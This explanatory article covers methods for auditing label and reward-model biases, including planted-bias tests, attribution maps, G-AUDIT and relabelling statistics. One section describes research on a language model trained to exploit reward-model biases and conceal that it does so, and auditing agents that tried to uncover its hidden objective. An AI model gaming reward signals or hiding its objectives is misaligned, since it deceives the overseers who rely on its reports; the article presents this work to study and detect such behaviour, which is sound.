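Property A counts as a bias if R(A) is positive and a separate language model, acting as judge, chooses the version with A less than half the time. The search then generates and tests variations of the most promising suggestions.

The reward model Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, often gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words. The search found this by accident. A typo in one of the sampled responses led to testing "minor spelling errors" as a property. Spelling errors lowered the score, but a later variation, "extra spacing between words", raised it.

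When prompts asked about events that had never happened, adding plausible false details also raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52, while the judge preferred the embellished version in only 15.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues speculate that such rewards help explain why training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each explanation of a reward model's scores in two ways. If the explanation is that the model rewards friendly phrasing, adding such phrasing to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. The researchers trained a language model to produce explanations that pass both tests. For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o,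 which had no such training. More than half of the trained model's explanations still failed, so an auditor should test every explanation and not rely on how convincing it sounds.

Editing responses gives stronger evidence about a reward model than correlation does, provided the edits change little else. But it does not show where a preference came from. Annotators may have rewarded made-up details stated confidently because they could not check them, which would put the bias in the labels. Few responses in a preference dataset are likely to contain extra spaces, so a reward model that responds to them may instead be reacting unpredictably to unfamiliar text. To connect a preference to the labels, the auditor has to count how often annotators chose responses with that property in the preference data.

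Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They correct simple biases by adjusting the finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise uses an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to find what a reward model is sensitive to, then edits its final layer. Neither repair changes the labels, so another developer who trains on the same data may get the same bias. Language models can learn to exploit such biases and hide that they do. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that does this, for testing auditing methods.

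### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of such an investigation in a commercial product. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider these increases alarming.

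The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the counts down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful only partly explained the habit of mentioning creatures, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

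That signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both cases during training, found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the habit had spread from outputs with the instruction to those without it. Some rewarded outputs contained creatures, and developers used the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could make creatures more common in later outputs. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

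OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI diagnosed the habit by counting the words over time and by personality, comparing reward scores for outputs with and without them, comparing mention rates with and without the Nerdy instruction, and searching the fine-tuning data. Its account does not describe using feature attribution, concept-based explanation, training-data attribution or sparse autoencoders. It also does not trace the habit to human annotators, so the case shows how a reward can spread a quirk but not how a labelling bias arises.

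Counting worked because anyone could search for the habit by name, and because OpenAI had the reward scores and the training data. A tendency to flatter users would be harder to count because it can take thousands of forms. Feature discovery could help with that, although a set of 32 broad features might well miss a habit as specific as mentioning goblins.

### Checking examples before training

A developer would rather find such examples before a model learns from them. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), offer a way to do this for traits that someone can describe, such as flattery or making things up. They resemble the concept activation vectors used on images. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases. This gives a direction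 v, which they use to score a training example:

score = [a(training response) − a(model's own response)] · v

The training response and the model's own response answer the same prompt, and a is the model's average activations over a response. Some prompts invite flattery whoever answers them, so the score subtracts the activations for the model's own response. A high score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. The researchers found that a dataset's average score predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the model, and that the scores could flag examples that looked harmless to a reader.

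An auditor could extend this to preference data by scoring both responses in each pair for flattery and checking whether annotators tend to choose the higher-scoring one. However, someone must first think of the trait to test. A high score also does not mean the label is wrong, because the more flattering response may be the more accurate one.

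## Testing whether the audit could have found the bias

An audit may find nothing either because the labels are sound or because its methods cannot detect what is wrong with them. A planted-bias test helps to distinguish these cases. The auditor adds a known bias to a copy of the data and checks whether the same methods find it. In the earlier examples, such as the relabelled digits and the shrunken outlines, the researchers knew what they had planted. An auditor usually has to find a bias that nobody has described, which is harder.

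### A hospital tag that gives away the answer

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder task. They trained neural networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray and to tell ten breeds of dog apart. In one version of the hand data, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the cue was stripes or a blurred background. The labels stayed correct, so this was collection bias, but a model can learn in the same way from a cue that swayed the annotators.

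The researchers then checked that each network had learned its cue by measuring a "spurious score". They took untagged images that the network did not classify as "pre-puberty", added the tag, and measured the share that the network now classified as "pre-puberty". If 180 out of 200 X-rays change to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They kept networks that scored above 0.85, called "flawed" here, and compared them with "sound" networks that scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

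Without this check, a method could fail to find the tag because the network did not use it. But the high threshold makes the test easier than most real audits, since an abuse filter is unlikely to change 85% of its answers because of a dialect. A method that succeeds on these networks may therefore still miss weaker biases, and one that fails will probably miss them too.

### Looking for a cue that the auditor knows about

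Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: integrated gradients, a plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared pairs of maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

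The known-cue measure compares a flawed network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good because it means the two maps are similar.

The false-alarm measure runs the same tagged images through a sound network and compares the resulting map with either the flawed network's map or the ideal one. Here a high score is bad because it means the map highlights a tag that the network does not use.

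The unknown-cue measure compares the maps that a flawed and a sound network produce for untagged images. It represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and happens to inspect images without it. If the maps look alike, the auditor cannot tell from them that the network is flawed. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
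|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: flawed network's map and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: sound network's map and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown cue: flawed and sound networks' maps, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. For the plain gradient, the difference between the two cases was only 0.09. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps matched the tag better for sound networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. An auditor who notices a highlighted tag should add the tag to other images and count how many predictions change, which is what the spurious score measures.

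The blurred background was harder to find. On hand X-rays, the known-cue scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps hardly matched the blurred area even though the networks relied on it. The paper's appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, with no explanation of the difference.

Concept activation vectors produced fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished flawed networks from sound ones, and the sound networks did not appear to rely on the cue. The method performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

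Influence functions also revealed the cues, but only when the test image contained one. For a tagged X-ray, the most influential training images included more tagged ones in a flawed network than in a sound one. Most of the flawed network's influential images also belonged to the correct class, which people sometimes take as a sign that a model works well. An auditor who checked only the class of these images would have trusted the flawed network more than the sound one.

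### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue scores that attribution maps do not reveal the tag to someone who does not know about it. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, but the other three scores, 0.35 to 0.39, do not, because they fall under weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. On ordinary X-rays, the flawed and sound networks produced visibly different maps.

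That difference may still be useless to an auditor. Two sound networks trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps, and none of the three measures compares two sound networks. If their maps also have a similarity of only 0.37, the tag has nothing to do with the difference. An auditor also doesn't normally have a sound network for comparison. The conclusion may well be right, but these three scores are not evidence for it.

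The results for the other methods support it better. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the rankings for flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly. They also examined a method that cuts images into segments and proposes each one as a concept, so nobody has to think of the tag. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

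Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that structural similarity is the wrong measure. They made artificial maps for a simple task with hearts and ovals. Ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score close to zero, so the meaning of a score evidently depends on the kind of map.

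Cardozo and colleagues replaced the measure with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether the explained model relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of results over three cues (a square, a stripe and random noise) on two collections of computer-generated shapes.

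| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Shapes in a 3D scene |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples (TracIn) | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

In the 3D scenes, the classifier identified flawed networks almost perfectly from maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have helped a person do the same. Yet for one of the cues, the unknown-cue measure gave a similarity of 0.83, which would count as high on Adebayo and colleagues' scale.

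So explanations can contain traces of a cue that people cannot see. But the classifier had learned from thousands of explanations marked "flawed" or "sound" for the same cue, which an auditor would not have. An auditor could create such a training set only by planting the cue in many copies of the data, and would have to suspect that cue first. The experiment also used images of simple shapes, so the result may not hold for X-rays.

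### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue and did not warn the other. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

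| What participants saw | Not warned: sound | Not warned: flawed | Warned: sound | Warned: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the flawed classifiers. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept scores did so.

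The explanations still had some effect on unwarned participants. Those who saw maps or concept scores rated flawed classifiers one point lower than sound ones, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided auditor would not stop a model from being used. The warning alone did not help either, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated flawed classifiers higher than sound ones.

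This result is less encouraging than the husky experiment, but many students in that experiment had suspected the snow before seeing any explanations. Checking for a tag with an attribution map requires an image that contains the tag and an explanation of the score for the class that the tag predicts. People who have never thought of the tag will meet both conditions only by luck.

### A hidden objective in a language model

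Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In 2025, four teams at Anthropic investigated a model that colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues write that its training included synthetic documents about 52 such biases, some of them absurd, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that researchers can measure success over many attempts by using AI agents as auditors. A single agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success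 rate rose to 42%.

Interpretability tools and a search that finds training documents by meaning rather than exact words were key to these successes. This supports giving auditors access to the training data. But a good search could find the reward models' biases because the documents described them in plain language. Annotators who misread a dialect leave no document saying so. The agents' success rates may also be too favourable, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

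Sheshadri and colleagues planted the objective in a second, openly available model and looked for traces of it with a sparse autoencoder. They found a feature that became active when the model exploited several of the biases, such as when it recommended films or added needless decimal places. In the original version of the model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who named it from ordinary examples would probably have overlooked it. The researchers do not know whether finding it would have helped a team.

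### Listing suspects from the records

Auditors do much better when they know which cue to test, so it makes sense to list suspected cues before computing any explanations. Many datasets record where, when and how someone collected each example. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks these attributes as possible shortcuts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) define two quantities for the ranking in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*.

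Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the label in bits, first without knowing the attribute and then knowing it. Suppose a dataset has 500 skin photographs from each of two clinics, and 60% of the first clinic's lesions are malignant but 20% of the second's. Overall, 40% are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Once we know the clinic, the average entropy is 0.846 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.125 bits. The utility would be zero if both clinics had the same share of malignant lesions. G-AUDIT also adjusts utility for chance and for the number of categories.

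Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. A model cannot use the clinic as a shortcut if nothing in the photographs reveals it. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute, tests it only on examples it was not trained on, and measures how much its predictions reveal about the true values.

ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example in which both quantities would be high. It involves two clinics, one that treated mainly patients at high risk of skin cancer and a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often placed rulers in its pictures. A model could identify the clinic from the camera or the ruler, then use the clinic to predict cancer.

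Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with incomplete records. The table shows some of the results.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original image's height was a more likely shortcut than anything about the patient. It probably indicates the camera or clinic, and the model could detect it even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

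The researchers planted an artificial marker in the images to test how much a utility as small as 0.05 could matter in practice. They made the marker easy to detect, varied its utility, and tested the trained models on images in which the marker predicted the wrong answer. When the marker's utility was similar to that of year or height, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their association with the label rarely reverses completely.

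They also examined 5,201 passages from medical records in which annotators had judged whether doctors used stigmatising language. For two of the three kinds of language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This does not rule out racial or gender bias, because patients' race and sex varied by specialty. All the obstetrics patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

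When a disease causes what an image shows, G-AUDIT trains the attribute model separately for each label, so that the model cannot predict the clinic from the disease. Drenkow and colleagues do not split the data this way when the label depends on the input, as it does when people read posts and label them as abusive, because splitting can make unrelated features look related. Suppose annotators flag a post if it contains swearing or is in dialect A, and swearing and dialect are unrelated. Among the flagged posts, all those without swearing must be in dialect A, so swearing appears to help predict the dialect.

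G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. If nobody recorded which pictures contain rulers, rulers will not appear in the ranking, although the clinic might. An attribute with high scores may be a legitimate predictor, and an expert has to judge whether it is. Low utility does not mean that the labels are accurate for every group. If annotators label ten malignant lesions on dark skin as benign and ten benign ones as malignant, the share of malignant labels stays the same, and skin colour still has no utility.

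### Planting a labelling bias

A list of suspects tells the auditor what to plant. The tag, stripes and blur were cues added to images with correct labels. To test for prejudiced annotators, the auditor has to change labels instead. For a suspected bias against dialect A, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose a stand-in for dialect A, such as another dialect that is about as common in the data and as hard to recognise, and whose labels nobody suspects.
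2. Make several copies of the data. In some, change a fixed share of the stand-in's harmless posts to "abusive". Leave the others unaltered.
3. Train a model on each copy and check whether it has learned the planted bias.
4. Give the models and data to an auditor who does not know which copies contain a bias, with the same tools and time as in the real audit.
5. Count how many planted biases the auditor finds and how many unaltered copies the auditor wrongly reports as biased.

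The auditor plants the bias in a stand-in for dialect A because dialect A's labels may already be biased. If the auditor added more bias there, the method might detect the combined effect but miss the original bias on its own.

The planted errors should also resemble the suspected ones. If annotators may have mistaken a greeting for a threat, the errors should be planted in posts containing that greeting, not in random posts in the dialect. A method that passes the test on a simpler dataset may still fail on the audited one. Influence scores, for example, picked out relabelled digits well but relabelled X-rays poorly.

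The third step matters because two models can learn different amounts from the same biased data. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a simulated clinical dataset with a planted gender bias. A logistic regression had a statistically significant gap of 0.256 between the sexes, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of only 0.055 that could easily be due to chance. An explanation of the random forest might reveal little of the bias because the model hadn't learned much of it. In that case, the auditor should try another kind of model before blaming the explanation method.

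Anyone reading the results should look at individual cases as well as averages. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that average scores can hide planted misbehaviour that a person notices in single examples.

Training the models also gives the auditor control over them. Several studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues have shown that whoever controls a model can make its explanations misleading, so an outside auditor should be cautious about relying only on a finished model from the developer.

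### How strong the planted bias should be

A method that detects a bias affecting half of a group's labels may miss one affecting a tenth of them, so the auditor should plant biases of several strengths, including the weakest that would matter in practice. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, did this for 12 methods for detecting traces of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, in embeddings. They generated random embeddings for two groups and shifted a few numbers in one group's embeddings relative to the other's. They measured the shift in standard deviations and repeated each setting ten times.

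| Size of the planted shift | Methods that reported a shortcut | Combined verdict (at least 7 of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 always did | No shortcut |
| 0.2 | 5 | No shortcut |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 | Shortcut |
| 0.8 or more | 8 | Shortcut |

Three of the methods flagged a shortcut in every dataset, including those without one. An auditor who ran one of them on real data would therefore get a positive result whether or not the data contained a shortcut. Running a method on unaltered copies exposes this fault, which tests using only planted biases would miss.

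Requiring seven of the twelve methods to agree prevented false alarms but made the audit miss the weakest shortcut. Four methods never reported anything on these data, because they depend on how a model learns or what it predicts, and three always did. A finding of bias therefore required four of the remaining five to agree, which is a stricter test than seven of twelve.

Two of the methods, a set of statistical tests and a comparison of group averages, detected even the weakest shift planted in random numbers. On real chest X-rays, neither detected a difference by sex, age or race in any of seven models' embeddings, although a simple classifier could recognise the patient's sex from most of the embeddings. Random numbers are evidently a poor substitute for the data under audit, so it is better to plant the bias in a copy of the real data.

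### How many planted biases are enough

Suppose an auditor finds all 10 planted biases. The true detection rate could still be well below 100%. If the method finds each bias with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of finding all n is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, this gives 0.74, so the test cannot rule out that the method misses about a quarter of such biases. The table shows how the bound rises with more tests.

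| Planted biases, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Misses lower the bound quickly. If the auditor finds 8 out of 10, the bound is 49%. Another of Anthropic's agents, which searches for worrying behaviour by holding many conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a bound of 39%.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If an auditor reports no bias in any of 10 unaltered copies, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, an auditor who checks 20 suspected cues should expect about five false alarms.

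These bounds apply only to biases like the planted ones. Ten copies with the same greeting mislabelled and different random seeds show how reliably the method finds that greeting, but little about how it would handle a different word. The auditor should vary the words, the groups and the pattern of errors, and report results separately for each strength of bias. In the failed search for dialect bias in tweets, a useful test would have planted a bias in an equally rare dialect. If the method had missed most of the planted biases, the empty word lists would have been no reason to trust the labels.

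## Confirming a suspected bias and correcting the data

If the search finds a dialect greeting that seems to raise a post's abuse score, the auditor still has to test separately whether the model uses the greeting and whether the labels on posts containing it are wrong.

### Editing the cue

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue, leave everything else alone and run the model again. In a post, the auditor might replace the greeting with its standard English equivalent. Like the random patches in the COVID-19 study, a control edit provides a comparison, such as swapping another word of similar length and frequency for a synonym:

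effect = average drop after replacing the cue − average drop after the control edit

Suppose 200 posts have an average abuse probability of 0.62, which falls to 0.41 without the greeting and to 0.59 after the control edit. Subtracting the control's drop of 0.03 from the greeting's drop of 0.21 gives an effect of 0.18. This average could reflect a moderate drop in every post or a very large drop in a few, so the auditor should also count how many posts cross the filter's threshold. Adding the greeting to posts that lack it is a useful second check, because a post with strong other evidence of abuse may keep its score when the greeting is removed.

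Someone who speaks the dialect should check whether the edits also make the posts friendlier or ruder, because the model may be responding to the change in tone rather than the dialect. With images, the result can depend on what replaces the cue, as it did with the strips of sky in the aeroplane pictures.

### Shortcut testing when the cue cannot be edited

Some attributes affect too much of an image to edit separately. A patient's age, for example, affects how the bones, heart and lungs look in an X-ray. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead varied how much information about age the network encoded. Their method, ShorT, trains many versions of a model and checks whether those that encode more of this information are also less fair.

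Each version has shared layers that process the X-ray and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. The shared layers learn from both:

update = disease gradient + k × age gradient

A positive k makes the shared layers carry more information about age, while a negative k removes some of that information by training them to make the age prediction worse. The researchers trained 125 models per experiment, using 25 values of k with five random seeds each.

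A simple age predictor, trained on top of each model's frozen shared layers, measured how much information about age the model had retained. For ordinary models of effusion (fluid around the lungs), the predictor was off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

To measure fairness, they estimated how fast the model's true positive and false positive rates changed with age, and averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get a score they called "separation". A score of 0 means no steady change with age, and 0.02 corresponds to a change in performance of about 22% per decade of age.

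The researchers also made a biased version of the effusion data by dropping many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced version in which the ages matched. They ran another experiment on skin photographs, with acne as the condition. The table shows the rank correlation between separation and the error in predicting age. A negative value means that models with less information about age were fairer.

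| Data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 | No |

The planted bias produced a much stronger correlation, and balancing the data removed it, which is good evidence that the method works. The acne result is less clear. Its correlation is nearly as large as the one for the original effusion data, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The acne models performed very differently by age, so an auditor should treat this result as undecided. Brown and colleagues note that ShorT tests whether shortcut learning is present but does not measure how strong it is.

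Their results also show that finding an attribute in a model's activations isn't enough to confirm bias. Among effusion models that predicted age about equally well, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

In another experiment, on enlarged hearts, models that carried more information about race were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured how well the models predicted race, rather than their error. Some of the fairer models diagnosed the condition as well as the original, so the developer could have reduced the unfairness without losing accuracy.

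ShorT needs a record of each patient's age or race, and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. It also calculates true and false positives from the recorded labels, so if doctors had systematically overlooked effusion in older patients, a model that did the same would look fair.

### Relabelling a random sample

To test the labels, the auditor draws a random sample of posts from each dialect and asks people who know the dialect to relabel them. The relabellers should see the same material as the original annotators, but not the original labels, the model's scores or any highlighted words. Mixing the two dialects makes it harder for them to guess what the audit is about. They normally use the original definition of "abusive", unless the auditor suspects the definition itself is at fault, such as a rule that any comment containing a slur is abusive.

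Suppose the auditor checks 100 labels per dialect, and the relabellers uphold 50 in dialect A and 90 in dialect B.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels upheld | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless posts with the label "abusive" | 45 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Abusive posts with the label "harmless" | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The gap is 40 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random sample to another, is

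√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.058

The 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.058, or about 29 to 51 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The lower rows show that the annotators missed abuse equally often in both dialects, but flagged 64% of the harmless posts in A and only 7% of those in B. If A's 50 errors had been split evenly between missed abuse and wrongly flagged posts, its labels would have been less reliable than B's but not harsher.

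Detecting a smaller gap requires a larger sample. If the true shares of correct labels were 80% and 90%, the auditor would need about 200 posts per dialect for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. The calculation also assumes that the posts are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few authors wrote most of them. Parikh and colleagues handle the same problem in medical images by resampling whole patients instead of single images, and an auditor can resample authors in the same way.

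Mistakes by the relabellers also affect the measured gap. If they mislabel a random 10% of posts in each dialect, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 32. If they make more mistakes in one dialect than the other, they can produce a measured gap where no true gap exists.

#### Why the sample must include every kind of label

To compare how often annotators wrongly flag harmless posts in two dialects, the auditor needs to recheck a sample of the unflagged posts as well as the posts labelled "abusive". Rechecking only the flagged posts saves money but can make even-handed annotators look prejudiced. Suppose dialects A and B have 1,000 posts each, of which 100 are abusive in A and 500 in B. The annotators catch all the abuse and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless posts in each dialect. In A, they flag 100 abusive posts and 90 harmless ones, so a recheck upholds 53% of the flags. In B, they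 flag 500 abusive posts and 50 harmless ones, so a recheck upholds 91%. The gap looks like prejudice against A, although the annotators treated harmless posts the same way in both dialects.

Checking only the examples that an explanation pointed to causes a related problem. Suppose dialect A has 10,000 posts, and the explanation leads the auditor to 200 posts labelled "abusive" that contain the greeting. The relabellers find that 160 of those labels (80%) are wrong. This figure says nothing about the other 9,800 posts, which the explanation did not select. If the relabellers then check a random 100 of those and find five errors, the estimated error rate for the dialect is

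0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065

That is 6.5%, or about 650 posts, so the explanation found only about a quarter of the errors. Five errors in 100 is an imprecise estimate, and the true rate for the whole dialect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. The explanation was still useful for finding posts to correct.

### Choosing relabellers and handling disagreement

The relabellers need the knowledge that the original annotators may have lacked. For dialect posts, this means people who use the dialect every day, preferably of different ages and from different places. For X-rays, it means specialists in the disease, although a laboratory test or later diagnosis, if available, is better evidence than another opinion. People who did the original labelling or first suspected the bias should not serve on the panel, because they have a stake in the result.

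Each person should label alone before any discussion, so that a confident member does not settle the question for everyone. The auditor can then report how much the conclusion depends on contested posts. Suppose each post in the example had three relabellers:

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| All three uphold the label | 42 | 85 |
| The relabellers split | 20 | 8 |
| All three reject the label | 38 | 7 |

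The majority still upholds 50 in A and 90 in B. Counting every split as upheld in A and rejected in B gives the smallest possible gap, which is still 23 points (62% against 85%), so the finding doesn't depend on how the auditor resolves the splits. If the gap had vanished, the auditor would have had to conclude that qualified people disagree about these posts.

After judging separately, the panel members can discuss their disagreements and settle those that come from a missing fact. Settling the rest by majority vote would in effect let the panel make policy, so the people responsible for the platform's rules have to decide those, or the developer can keep the range of opinion in the labels.

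### Correcting labels and examples

Relabelling is the natural remedy for wrong labels. Its main drawback is cost, so developers are tempted to correct labels by rule, as in the experiment that flipped preference labels on refusals. If the developer changed all 200 greeting posts to "harmless", the 40 abusive posts among them would get a wrong label.

Dropping mislabelled posts takes less work than relabelling them, but it can leave a new bias. In the sample from dialect A, dropping the 50 mislabelled posts leaves 25 abusive and 25 harmless ones, which raises the abusive share from 30% to 50%. In dialect B, the share hardly changes, with 25 of the 90 remaining posts abusive. A model trained on the remaining posts could learn that dialect A is more abusive, even though all their labels are correct.

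Dropping examples works better against collection bias. Brown and colleagues dropped examples to balance the ages in their effusion data. The resulting models were fairer and diagnosed effusion just as well, with an AUC of 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data.

Collecting new data is the most expensive remedy, but sometimes it is the only one. If a dataset has hardly any harmless posts in a dialect, relabelling cannot supply them. The new examples should include every label. If a developer collected only harmless posts from a new website, the site's formatting would become a cue for "harmless", much as the source of an X-ray became a cue for COVID-19.

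### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training without changing its label. Jiang and Nachum prefer it to changing labels partly because a court might treat altered labels as falsified data. This concern seems less pressing when a panel has documented that a label was a mistake.

Their method assumes that biased annotators stay as close to the true labels as their bias allows. In the simplest case, the bias then multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor throughout the group:

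recorded odds = true odds × e^(−λ)

Suppose a post in dialect A has a 20% chance of being abusive, which is odds of 0.25, and λ is −1. The recorded odds are 0.25 × 2.72, or 0.68, so annotators call such posts abusive about 40% of the time. Giving "abusive" labels in A a weight of 0.27 and "harmless" labels a weight of 0.73 brings the odds back to 0.25. The developer doesn't know λ, so the algorithm searches for it:

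1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far its predictions break a chosen fairness rule, for example by comparing the share of posts it flags in A with the share it flags overall.
3. If it flags too many posts in A, lower λ. If it flags too few, raise λ.
4. Set the weight of each positive label in A to e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and of each negative label to 1 / (1 + e^λ), then retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

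The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Correction raised accuracy on the true labels from 88.18% to 96.16%, compared with 97.85% for a model trained on the true labels. But they told the algorithm that 10% of the digits should be "2"s, which an auditor would not normally know.

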